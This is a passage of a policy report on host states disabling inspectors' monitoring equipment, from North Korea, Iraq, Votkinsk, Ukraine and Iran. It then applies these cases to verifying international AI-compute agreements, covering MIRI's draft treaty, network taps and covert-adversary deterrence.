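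Six months later North Korea ordered the equipment removed again. It launched a rocket on 5 April 2009, and the Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. UN News' *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea* (2009) reports that North Korea ended its cooperation with the agency the next day. It told the inspectors to remove their equipment and leave, and said it would reactivate all its facilities and reprocess the spent fuel. The inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras on 15 April and left on 16 April, according to the IAEA (2009). North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon on 25 May. By 2025 no IAEA inspector had returned, and the agency was monitoring Yongbyon mainly through satellite images.

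In both September 2008 and April 2009, North Korea asked the agency to remove its monitoring equipment and said within two days that it would restart the reprocessing plant. In 2008, however, it had asked for something the United States could give, and it did not expel the inspectors.

### Iraq in 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to keep it from rebuilding them. Much of the later work was monitoring dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. Remote cameras sent pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad, and air samplers at some sites collected traces of chemicals.

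On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on the inspection teams. From 3 to 7 November it stopped teams with American members from entering sites. Richard Butler, the commission's chairman, refused to send teams without Americans. During the same days, Iraq moved equipment out of view of the cameras, and some of the screens in Baghdad went dark.

The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997) gives Butler's account from 7 November. Iraq had started turning the lights back on, but according to Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, "there was nothing there". Other cameras that had shown weapons-related items the day before now showed sandbags. Butler did not know whether the items were behind the sandbags or somewhere else. He also did not know how many sites were affected, because the obstruction was continuing.

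The air samplers failed because they needed regular visits. Inspectors had to change the cassette that held each sample and take it to a laboratory in Baghdad, and at one site Iraq would not let them. Butler said some of the monitored plants could switch to chemical weapons work within days, using equipment that could make either aspirin or mustard gas.

Iraq denied tampering with any camera. In the *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'Affaires*, its acting envoy to the United Nations, Saeed Hasan, passed on the foreign minister's explanation that Iraq had moved the equipment because it feared an American attack like the missile strike of 1993. The minister wrote that Iraq would put everything back, invite the inspectors to check it and use none of it for banned work in the meantime. He said that one of the commission's cameras had been damaged, but only because a rocket engine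 exploded on a test stand.

The explosion could explain one broken camera, but not the sandbags. The fear of attack is more credible and may explain why the equipment was moved. It doesn't explain why Iraq told the Council only on 6 November, a day after Butler had complained.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1137 (1997)*, adopted unanimously on 12 November, condemned Iraq for moving the equipment and tampering with the cameras, among other things, and banned the officials responsible from foreign travel. The next day Iraq ordered the commission's American staff to leave the country. Butler withdrew most of the others, leaving a skeleton staff to look after the premises and the equipment. The skeleton staff could still watch the screens, but Butler told reporters it would be misleading to suggest that this gave him any confidence, according to the United Nations (1997). He said each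 day since 29 October had harmed the monitoring.

Russia brokered a settlement on 20 November. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the commission's full staff, including the Americans, returned the next day and resumed inspections on the 22nd. By then Iraq had blocked or halted inspections for 19 days, longer than Butler thought some plants needed to start making chemical weapons.

The inspectors then tried to find out what had happened to the equipment. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) reports that Iraq had returned it at all the facilities they had visited by then. They had found no sign of misuse except for one possible case at a chemical plant, which they were still investigating. Iraq had not supplied all the information they had asked for about the move. A month after the return, the commission still could not rule out misuse.

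By then the dispute had shifted to the "presidential" sites, which Iraq said no inspector would ever enter. Butler asked for a list or a map of them. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, refused, saying a map would help the United States bomb the sites. He offered to supply one if the president of the Security Council guaranteed in writing that this would never happen. Butler could not give that guarantee. Iran has made much the same argument since 2025, and Grossi cannot give such a guarantee either.

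According to the Acronym Institute, Butler wrote in April 1998 that the crisis had stopped virtually all progress in verifying Iraq's disarmament, and that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded. On 31 October, Iraq ended all the commission's activities. The staff left, returned briefly in November and withdrew for the last time in December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

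### The scanner at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. To check that neither country was still making them, American inspectors lived at the gate of a missile plant in Votkinsk, in central Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each government was therefore both a host and an inspector.

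The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Americans worried an SS-20 could leave the plant inside an SS-25's canister. Measuring the canister from outside could not rule this out, so they brought in CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to examine a missile inside a railcar.

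American inspectors could not start their X-ray machine without Soviet cooperation. Soviet engineers built the structures that housed it, and Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, the equipment and finally the operating procedures, according to the official history of the American inspection agency, available on the Federation of American Scientists' website. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum authorising the equipment, but in late February 1990 Soviet officials raised new concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety.

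On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans took the usual measurements and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused because it had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. According to a later chapter of the same history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides compromised by moving the railcar into a climate-controlled building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments talked.

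This lasted until the evening of 9 March, when Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that his government had been denied its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister for a visual examination, as the treaty allowed. The Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left the same day after only manual inspection.

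James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days on the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do. By the end of March the scanner was in use on railcars.

The inspectors lost much less at Votkinsk than at Yongbyon or in Iraq. They were on site, they could still measure every railcar, and the treaty gave them a second way to look inside a canister. The Soviet Union also had reasons to settle. Its own inspectors depended on American cooperation at Magna, and the two countries were negotiating a treaty on long-range missiles that would probably need the same kind of inspection. It is hard to tell how much either reason mattered. The history mentions no American threat to retaliate at Magna, and the Soviet objections may have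 been sincere, since changes in procedure were enough to resolve them.

### Ukraine before and after the 2022 invasion

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of their invasion, and the Zaporizhzhya plant about a week later. In early March the IAEA stopped receiving data from the monitoring systems it had installed at both. The agency could not restore either connection at first, according to an IAEA update, but it was receiving data from Zaporizhzhya again later that month.

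Recovery took longer at Chornobyl. Inspectors and technicians visited the site after the Russian troops left, and the agency then reported that it had fully recovered the data from all its unattended monitoring systems. It had also set up new satellite transmission channels, according to another IAEA update.

At Zaporizhzhya, where Russian forces stayed, the agency lost the connection to its monitoring equipment at the end of May, regained it in June and soon lost it again. IAEA's *Update 84* (2022) reports the new loss and adds that the agency had not been able to visit the plant since before the war. It was also unclear which country was the host, because Ukraine had signed the safeguards agreement and Ukrainian staff ran the reactors, but Russia controlled the site. An inspector in that position needs the cooperation of two governments at war with each other. Nobody announced that the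 agency's equipment had to be removed, so the case is weak evidence of what a host can gain by a shutdown, but it does show that a link can fail for weeks without anyone ordering it.

From 2014, the Special Monitoring Mission (SMM) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states, recorded violations of the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine between the Ukrainian army and the Russian-backed armed groups that held parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The ceasefire agreements provided for the observers to use cameras and drones. OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) counts the impediments they faced in the second half of 2020. Few inspectors have published such a detailed count.

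Of the mission's 27 cameras, 19 were in areas under government control, only four were in areas that the armed groups held, and four were between the two. The mission blamed the imbalance on the armed groups, who had refused the support it needed to install more. By refusing such support, a host can limit monitoring without removing any cameras.

The mission's long-range drones had their GPS signal disrupted 98 times in 141 flights. The mission attributed this to jamming or probable jamming but could not say who was responsible, because a jammer can work from many kilometres away and the drones often flew near the front line. Soldiers or fighters also shot at its small drones 17 times, nine times on the government's side and eight on the other. However, 93% of all restrictions on the mission's movement occurred in areas outside government control.

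Cameras were easy to damage and slow to replace. On 2 June 2020 the mission lost the pictures from its cameras near Petrivske, and a patrol found the next day that small-arms fire had hit both camera housings (OSCE, 2020). The system was still out of order at the end of the year because the mission could not get the security guarantees it needed to replace it. Elsewhere, repair crews had to wait for mines to be cleared from around a camera.

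At a mine near Donetsk, the mission's camera stood on a tower that the armed groups controlled. On 14 April 2021 one of their senior members asked to put a camera on the mission's mast, and the mission refused. Three nights later the mission's camera recorded two men fixing a frame and what looked like a second camera to the mast. When a patrol arrived on 19 April, it found wires running from the new devices to a position of the armed groups about 50 metres away, and somebody had cut the ladder to the roof. The armed groups had not touched the mission's camera, but the mission switched it off that day to avoid interference with its monitoring, OSCE (2021) reports.

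The OSCE's leaders condemned the attacks on its equipment and repeatedly asked for free movement. In autumn 2021 the mission still could not do its full work across the front line. After the invasion in 2022, Russia blocked an extension of the mission's mandate, and the mission closed that year.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Means | Notice | How soon the inspector knew | What the host wanted | Response | Did monitoring return? |
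|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1990 | Let three missiles leave unscanned | Objections from late February | At once | Changes to the scanner's procedures | Diplomatic protest, expert talks | Yes, by the end of March |
| Iraq, 1997 | Barred Americans, moved equipment, obscured cameras, blocked cassette changes | None for the moved equipment | Within days, from screens and blocked visits | Fewer Americans on the teams | Condemnation, travel ban, Russian mediation | Yes, after 19 days, but Iraq ended it in 1998 |
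| North Korea, 2002 | Cut seals, disabled cameras, expelled inspectors | 9 days | At once | Officially, electricity | Appeals and criticism from the IAEA | Yes, after four and a half years |
| North Korea, 2008 | Had the IAEA remove its equipment, then barred access | A threat in August, then a same-day request | At once | Removal from the US terrorism list | The United States removed it | Yes, after about three weeks |
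| North Korea, 2009 | Had the IAEA remove its equipment, expelled inspectors | 1 day | At once | No stated price | No return to monitoring agreed | No |
| Eastern Ukraine (OSCE), 2017–2021 | Gunfire, jamming, refused installation and repairs | Usually none | Lost signal at once, cause often the next day or never | Not stated | Public condemnation | In part, until the mission closed in 2022 |
| Ukraine (IAEA), 2022 | Data links failed under occupation | None | When data stopped arriving | No demand made | Visits, satellite links | Yes at Chornobyl, on and off at Zaporizhzhya |
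| Iran, 2022 | Ordered 27 cameras removed | 1 day | At once | Leverage over the 2015 deal, probably retaliation | No penalty for the removal itself | In part, after 11 months |

### Bargaining move or breakout?

When an inspector loses its cameras, it most needs to know whether the host is bargaining or is about to do what the agreement forbids. North Korea was bargaining in 2008, as were Iraq in 1997 and Iran in 2022, at least in part. North Korea's 2002 shutdown came almost four years before a nuclear test, and its 2009 shutdown came less than six weeks before one. But by 2009 North Korea already had plutonium and a tested weapon, so it did not need to shut out the inspectors in April to carry out the May test.

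A host can also have both motives. North Korea may well have hoped in 2002 that breaking the seals would restart the oil shipments. If so, the plutonium was its fallback when they did not resume. A host can start with a threat and carry it out later, and when it cuts the first seal it may not have decided whether it will.

Whether the host expelled the inspectors was a somewhat better guide to what followed than what it did to the cameras. North Korea sent inspectors home in 2002 and 2009 but let them stay in 2008, and the Soviet Union never asked the Americans to leave Votkinsk. Iraq fits less neatly, since it expelled only the Americans and Butler chose to withdraw most of the rest. The decision to expel inspectors or let them stay probably reflects the host's intentions rather than causing them. A government that expects to make a deal within weeks has little reason to expel inspectors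 it would soon readmit.

Detecting a shutdown quickly made little difference. Inspectors usually knew within a day, either because they were standing next to the equipment or because a screen went blank. They were slower to learn the cause, and the OSCE never learned it for most of the jammed drones. Advance notice also helped little. In 2002 the IAEA had nine days' notice but could do little except write letters. Notice does at least give inspectors time to collect their recordings, which may matter more than the cameras.

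How much data the inspector recovered afterwards depended mostly on whether the equipment had kept working. At Chornobyl it had, and the agency recovered all the data. In Iraq the cameras had been facing sandbags, and no later visit could recover the missing pictures.

### What it cost the hosts

The shutdowns themselves brought few penalties. Iraq's travel ban is the only sanction in these cases whose stated reasons included tampering with cameras, and it was to end as soon as Butler reported that Iraq was giving full access. The Security Council also sanctioned North Korea in 2006 and 2009, but because of its nuclear tests. In 2008 North Korea got what it had asked for after removing the equipment.

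Iraq probably suffered the most, though indirectly. The Council had made the end of its oil embargo depend on proof that Iraq had disarmed, and the commission could not supply that proof while Iraq was obstructing it, so each month of obstruction prolonged the sanctions. The Soviet Union faced a formal protest and some embarrassment. North Korea lost a possible route to aid and normal relations, but it may have thought nuclear weapons were worth more.

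These eight cases come from only five countries, and three of the cases are from North Korea, so they cannot show how often hosts act against inspectors or which penalties would stop them. People also wrote about these cases because something went wrong, which leaves out hosts that had the same leverage and never used it. The IAEA has equipment in 59 states, and very few of them have become known for ordering it out. Some of the others may have been deterred by what they would lose, while others may have had nothing to hide. Quiet pressure, such as a visa that arrives a month late, is also missing unless an inspector publishes it. The OSCE published a count of 193 restrictions in six months.

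## Does the law stop a host from switching the equipment off?

A host that switches off an inspector's camera may be breaking a treaty or only withdrawing voluntary cooperation, depending on what it agreed to before the camera was installed. Some agreements give the host considerable freedom to do so.

### What a safeguards agreement requires

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons accept safeguards agreements based on a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement follows the model closely, and its article on instruments, as the IAEA published it, is almost word for word the same.

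The model agreement gives the agency a general right to use surveillance, but under paragraph 75 the agency can install its own equipment or apply seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", the detailed side agreement it makes with each state. A host can therefore negotiate over a camera before the agency installs it. Once the side agreement lists the camera, the host needs the agency's consent to remove it lawfully.

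The model is vaguer about electricity and data lines. When inspectors need services that are available in the country, the state "shall facilitate the procurement" of them, but the paragraph does not mention power, light or a network link. Broader duties partly fill this gap. The state must also cooperate, take the steps inspectors need to work effectively, and issue visas as quickly as possible. Cutting the power to a listed camera would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, so an inspector who found the plant's circuit breaker open would probably have to ask someone to close it.

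Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the IAEA's model agreement deal with a host that doesn't cooperate. If the agency's board decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to take that step without delay, even while a dispute is pending. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it may report the state to the Security Council. The agency's statute also lets it cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership rights.

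The board only has to find that the agency can no longer rule out that someone took material, and a shutdown can create that situation. It does not have to show that anyone did. But it must first consider how much assurance the remaining safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

Most other disputes can go to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and if either has not done so within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. By then, the six-camera server with 48 hours of backup power would have been off for four weeks.

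### Protection for the inspector's property

The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) separately protects equipment the agency owns. The agency's property is immune from confiscation, search and "any other form of interference" by a government, court or legislature, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The agency's documents are inviolable, which arguably covers recordings, and the state may not censor its official communications or stop it from using codes. The agency is also exempt from restrictions on importing articles for official use, so customs may not hold back spare batteries for its equipment.

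These rules bind only the states that have accepted them. Under the model safeguards agreement, other states must still grant whatever immunities the agency needs to work effectively.

The phrase "any other form of interference" is broad enough to cover unplugging a camera. A host could argue that it never touched the camera and only stopped supplying its own electricity. The property articles of the agreement published by the Centre for International Law don't resolve this, because their only mention of utilities requires the agency to pay the usual charges for them.

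The agency's strongest claim of interference probably concerns Karaj, where Iran itself took down four cameras and kept them for ten weeks. The rule is harder to apply to the removals of June 2022, because the agency's own inspectors took down and sealed the first cameras (Murphy 2022). The agency still legally owned the cameras, but Iran had stopped the recording in the workshops it didn't want monitored, without confiscating anything.

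### Stricter rules at the missile plants

The 1987 missile treaty gave inspectors much firmer rights than the IAEA has. Under its inspection protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the host could not "interfere with the installed equipment" or restrict inspectors' access to it. The inspectors could build permanent monitoring systems at the plant gate, repair and replace them, and install their own main and back-up power supplies. If the inspectors asked and paid, the host had to prepare the site, including trenches and utility connections, and provide at least two telephone lines to their embassy.

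In exchange, the host's escorts examined the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country, with the inspectors watching, until both sides were satisfied that it could do nothing unconnected with the treaty. If an item failed this test, the host could impound it until the team went home. Equipment stored at the point of entry stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a room that neither side could open alone. On short visits to missile bases, inspectors could not take photographs themselves. They asked their escort to take the picture with an instant camera that the inspectors had brought, and each side kept a print.

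Even with these rules, the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk did not start running on time. The protocol gave the Americans the right to install imaging equipment, but a joint commission had to settle how inspectors would use their instruments (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). A disagreement over procedures could therefore delay equipment that the treaty expressly allowed. As a fallback, the Americans could look inside a canister, but only eight times a year.

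### Why Iran removed some cameras and left others

*Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, by Davenport and Masterson, traces Iran's monitoring obligations to two documents, the safeguards agreement of 1974 and the nuclear deal of 2015. In 2022 Iran removed only the cameras it had accepted under the deal. Iran's atomic energy organisation complained that the IAEA had mistaken Iran's goodwill for a duty, according to IRNA's *Iran Stops IAEA's Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (2022). The organisation's spokesman said the enrichment plant at Fordow had no camera "beyond Safeguards obligations", according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper.

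The line follows from what the model agreement covers. Its safeguards apply to nuclear material, and a workshop that makes rotor tubes contains none. The agreement also excludes mining and ore processing. The agency therefore needed Iran's consent under the deal to watch these activities. The enrichment monitor at Natanz was the exception, because it measured uranium that the agency was already safeguarding. Iran could still call it an extra, presumably because the two sides had never included it in their safeguards arrangements.

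The legal difference protected the inspectors' remaining access until the attacks of June 2025. Iran may have held back more from fear of the consequences than from respect for the treaty, but breaking the treaty would have had worse consequences partly because it was binding.

### Leaving the treaty

A host can also end its obligations lawfully. The safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and the NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

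The equipment should stay on during the notice period. A host that follows the withdrawal procedure therefore gives inspectors at least three months to collect recordings and governments three months to respond. North Korea gave only nine days in 2002. It cut the seals and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month, so it was still a member when it shut down the monitoring.

The IAEA model gives a state one way to take material out of safeguards without leaving, which is to use the material in a military activity that its other commitments don't forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the agency how much material is involved and arrange with it when safeguards will stop and resume, but the agency has no say over the military activity itself. The model gives states no general right to suspend safeguards, which supports Grossi's answer to the Iranian law of July 2025.

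### Objections a host can fairly raise

The most obvious worry is spying, since a camera in a sensitive plant might record more than its owner admits. The treaties address this risk. Under the IAEA model, a state can reject individual inspectors and keep sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors come to read them. The missile treaty let the host examine the equipment. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends extensive vetting of network taps and sensors, because a device that reads data passing between chips could also steal an AI model.

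A host's safety concerns are easier to accommodate. Inspectors must avoid affecting the safe operation of a plant, and a host may refuse to let them drill into a wall or run a cable past a reactor's controls.

Fear of attack is the hardest objection to answer. The agency must protect confidential information, but the model text lets it give specific information to its board when the board needs it to carry out the agreement. The United States has a seat on that board and has bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so Iran could worry about where its declarations might end up even if nothing leaks.

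The agency's reply relies on paragraph 76 of the model agreement. If a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require longer limits on access, the state and the agency must promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. The state can decide alone that the circumstances are unusual, but it must work out those arrangements with the agency. The Soviet objections at Votkinsk ended in revised procedures, and Iran's suspicions about the Karaj cameras ended with its experts examining a sample camera.

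This is a good reply to a host that wants monitoring to continue in some form. It is weaker when the two sides cannot agree, because paragraph 76 sets no deadline and provides no interim arrangement, so a host can prolong the talks while the equipment's batteries run down. The paragraph also does not help a host whose real demand is protection from attack.

### What a recorded breach is worth

If the law cannot keep a camera running, its main use may be to establish that switching the camera off was wrong. The Iranian case gives this some support, because Iran was referred to the Security Council for breaching its binding safeguards agreement, not for removing the 27 cameras. An inspector that wants a shutdown to count as a breach should therefore get its equipment written into a binding agreement.

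But the referral came about seven years after Iran's first failures to cooperate, and it may bring no new penalties. A recorded breach lets governments that want to act do so without first proving what happened inside the building, but it does little to persuade other governments to act.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to treat a refusal more seriously. An agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation, or the parties could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption. The model safeguards agreement comes close to such a presumption because it lets the board act when the agency is unable to verify, but the board decides whether to do so.

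The first option is simpler because nobody has to guess the host's motives, but the presumption can be wrong. It fits North Korea in 2002 but may have been unfair to the Soviet Union at Votkinsk.

The presumption that a host that refuses inspection is cheating becomes less reliable the more often honest hosts refuse. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 hosts are cheating, and that half of the cheats and 5% of the honest hosts refuse inspection. Then 50 cheats and 45 honest hosts would refuse, so the presumption would be right only 53% of the time. If good procedures for handling secrets and safety cut the honest refusal rate to 1%, only nine honest hosts would refuse, and the presumption would be right 85% of the time. Addressing hosts' fair objections therefore makes any remaining refusals stronger evidence of cheating.

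### What a draft AI treaty provides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require all but the smallest groups of AI chips to be in declared, monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the inspections.

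Article VII requires states to accept continuous on-site verification, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and chips that the council can switch off remotely. If the technical body decides it can no longer be sure what the chips are doing, the host must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. Under the IAEA model, which has no such rule, a nuclear plant may keep running after its cameras stop. But Article VII relies on the host to turn off the chips, and if the host has just expelled the inspectors, there may be nobody there to see whether it did.

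The draft is less specific about the equipment. It forbids states from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, but has no such rule for devices inside a data center and no article on who supplies power to those devices. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later. Their draft also bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a facility where a monitored training run takes place. This protects the host's secrets but could leave the evidence in the host's building, as happened with the recordings in Iran.

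A state that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. The council can also order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the host give up chips, or call for sanctions.

All of this would work much better against a third country than against the United States or China. The council acts by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision, so either country could block a challenge inspection of its own data centers or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions, probably including an order to power off its own chips.

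The draft leaves other states one remedy that needs no vote. Under Article XII, any party may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centers, if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the party should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. The council reviews each action but does not have to approve it in advance.

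A host that ends monitoring would clearly violate Article VII, but the draft leaves open whether this would also count as credible evidence. The draft would treat unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, but this presumption doesn't cover a refusal to be monitored. So when inspectors know least, a rival would have to decide for itself whether an unmonitored data center justified an attack. Adding the presumption that Baker and colleagues describe would answer the legal question, but it would also make an innocent refusal much more dangerous.

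The withdrawal article requires more than any of the older treaties do. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its monitored chips and chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them under supervision. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for this and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have to give up the chips it needed, so it would have a strong reason to skip the notice and keep them.

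## What does ownership protect against, and what does it leave exposed?

Security engineers look for three properties in any system that handles information. Integrity means that the record is true and nobody has forged or altered it. Confidentiality means that only the agreed data leave the site. Availability means that the device keeps working and its data keep arriving. An inspector that designs, programs and seals its own devices greatly improves their integrity, but it has to negotiate confidentiality with the host. Neither a treaty nor legal ownership can keep an inspector's camera running, so availability lasts only as long as the host provides it.

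### Why faking a record is harder than stopping it

Signatures on the IAEA's pictures can show that a picture is genuine, but they don't guarantee that it will arrive. The same limit applies to equipment for AI data centers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, proposes putting network taps on the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. The taps would send the inspector hashes, short fingerprints that commit the host to the content of the traffic without revealing it. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to feed the matching data into isolated computers on its own site, which would rerun the AI work and check it against the agreed rules. To fool this system, the host would need to make the taps produce plausible hashes that still matched when checked. If it switched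 the taps off, the hashes would stop and the inspector would notice.

Integrity also has limits, and most of them come from physical custody. A valid signature doesn't show that the camera was pointing at the right thing, so no signature check would have detected Iraq's sandbags. Cankaya points out that the host could also test attacks in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only those that proved reliable. The design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will supplement the seals and signing keys by watching the monitoring equipment for as long as it is in use, which means an inspector needs some presence in the building even to protect integrity.

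### How protecting the host's secrets gives it another switch

Inspector ownership makes confidentiality harder to achieve, because the host has to let a rival's device read traffic that may include customers' data and trade secrets.

In Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything the taps send out, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the taps send only hashes. A malicious tap could still hide data in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so equipment controlled by the host then receives the signal and retransmits it. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which can detect any change.

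This protects the host's secrets without weakening integrity, but the inspector's evidence has to pass through the host's own hardware. Although the host cannot alter a hash unnoticed, it can stop all of them by switching off that hardware, without touching anything the inspector owns.

The underlying data also stay with the host. After a shutdown, the inspector would still have every hash it had received, but it could not learn what data they represented unless the host produced them. Under Cankaya's rule, a host fails the check outright if it cannot produce data matching a hash that the inspector has picked.

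### The cheat who does not want to be caught

Cankaya's design assumes a host that breaks the rules will want to hide it. The assumption comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied parties that want to compute a joint result without revealing their private data to one another, as in an electronic auction. Until then, cryptographers had mainly designed for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious one may do anything. Protocols safe against malicious opponents were usually too slow to use.

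Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many parties in business, politics and diplomacy.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. The requirement scales with *p* because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred cannot be caught in half of all runs.

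In one protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other opens all but one to check them, then uses the unopened one. If the first party doctors one of ten copies, it escapes detection only when that copy is the one left unopened, so it gets caught about 90% of the time.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements and puts it as a rule. Cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

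If a host would gain 20 from cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. Random sampling can reach that level with few checks. If a share *v* of the host's computations breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* computations at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ, assuming every check works. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks would detect a 1% violation rate 95% of the time, however many computations the host runs.

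Nuclear inspectors also aim for detection probabilities below 100%. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists desired probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% for low, medium and high verification levels. By Cankaya's rule, even a 20% chance of detection would deter a state that stood to lose more than five times what it could gain.

### When the host stops hiding

A host that openly switches off the monitoring no longer cares about being caught, so the covert model does not describe it. The chance of detection is already 100%, and the rule reduces to

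cost > gain.

When the inspector is already certain to detect interference, stronger keys and better seals cannot make detection more likely. Ownership doesn't change what the host gains or loses by disabling the equipment, except that it gives the inspector a legal claim that the host interfered with its property.

Aumann and Lindell don't claim to solve this problem. They note that no protocol can stop a party from quitting early, so they allow quitting in the ideal case they use to measure security and don't count it as cheating. An adversary may even collect its own result and then prevent the others from getting theirs. Similarly, a state could benefit from a rival's restraint for several years and then shut out the inspectors.

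They also define a stricter kind of security, in which a party caught cheating learns nothing from its attempt. Under the looser kinds, the party may keep what it learned, which they compare to letting a bank robber keep the money. A host that openly shuts down monitoring is like that robber, because detection alone takes nothing away from it.

Better equipment may even push a host towards an open shutdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host gains 30 from cheating secretly but loses 100 if caught. It gains 40 from an open shutdown, because it can work faster when it isn't hiding its work, and loses 35 through sanctions and reduced trade.

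| Chance of detecting secret cheating | Value of secret cheating | Value of open shutdown | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 − 35 = 5 | Cheats in secret |
| 90% | 30 − 90 = −60 | 40 − 35 = 5 | Shuts down openly |

The better equipment has ended the secret cheating, and other governments now learn of the breach at once instead of probably never. That helps them, but the host still breaks the agreement. To make it comply, those governments would have to raise the penalty for an open shutdown above 40, which no camera or network tap can do.

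Scher and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their draft treaty, writing that its methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". The treaty relies on nonproliferation and enforcement to address those. The nonproliferation measures begin with export controls and are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. A member that already has a data center full of AI chips could use them without importing anything, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on enforcement against such a host.

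### Why extra layers do little against a shutdown

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a host would have to defeat all six to cheat in secret.

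The layers are less independent when the host stops cooperating, because it runs the building that contains the chips, the taps and the sensors. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much this matters.

Suppose that each of three technical layers misses cheating 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of the time.

Now add a 5% chance that the host shuts off all three. The chance that the inspector sees nothing becomes

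0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051, or about 5.1%.

Nearly all of that total comes from the shutdown. A fourth layer of the same quality in the same building would lower the total only to 5.0%, while halving the chance of a shutdown would lower it to 2.6%.

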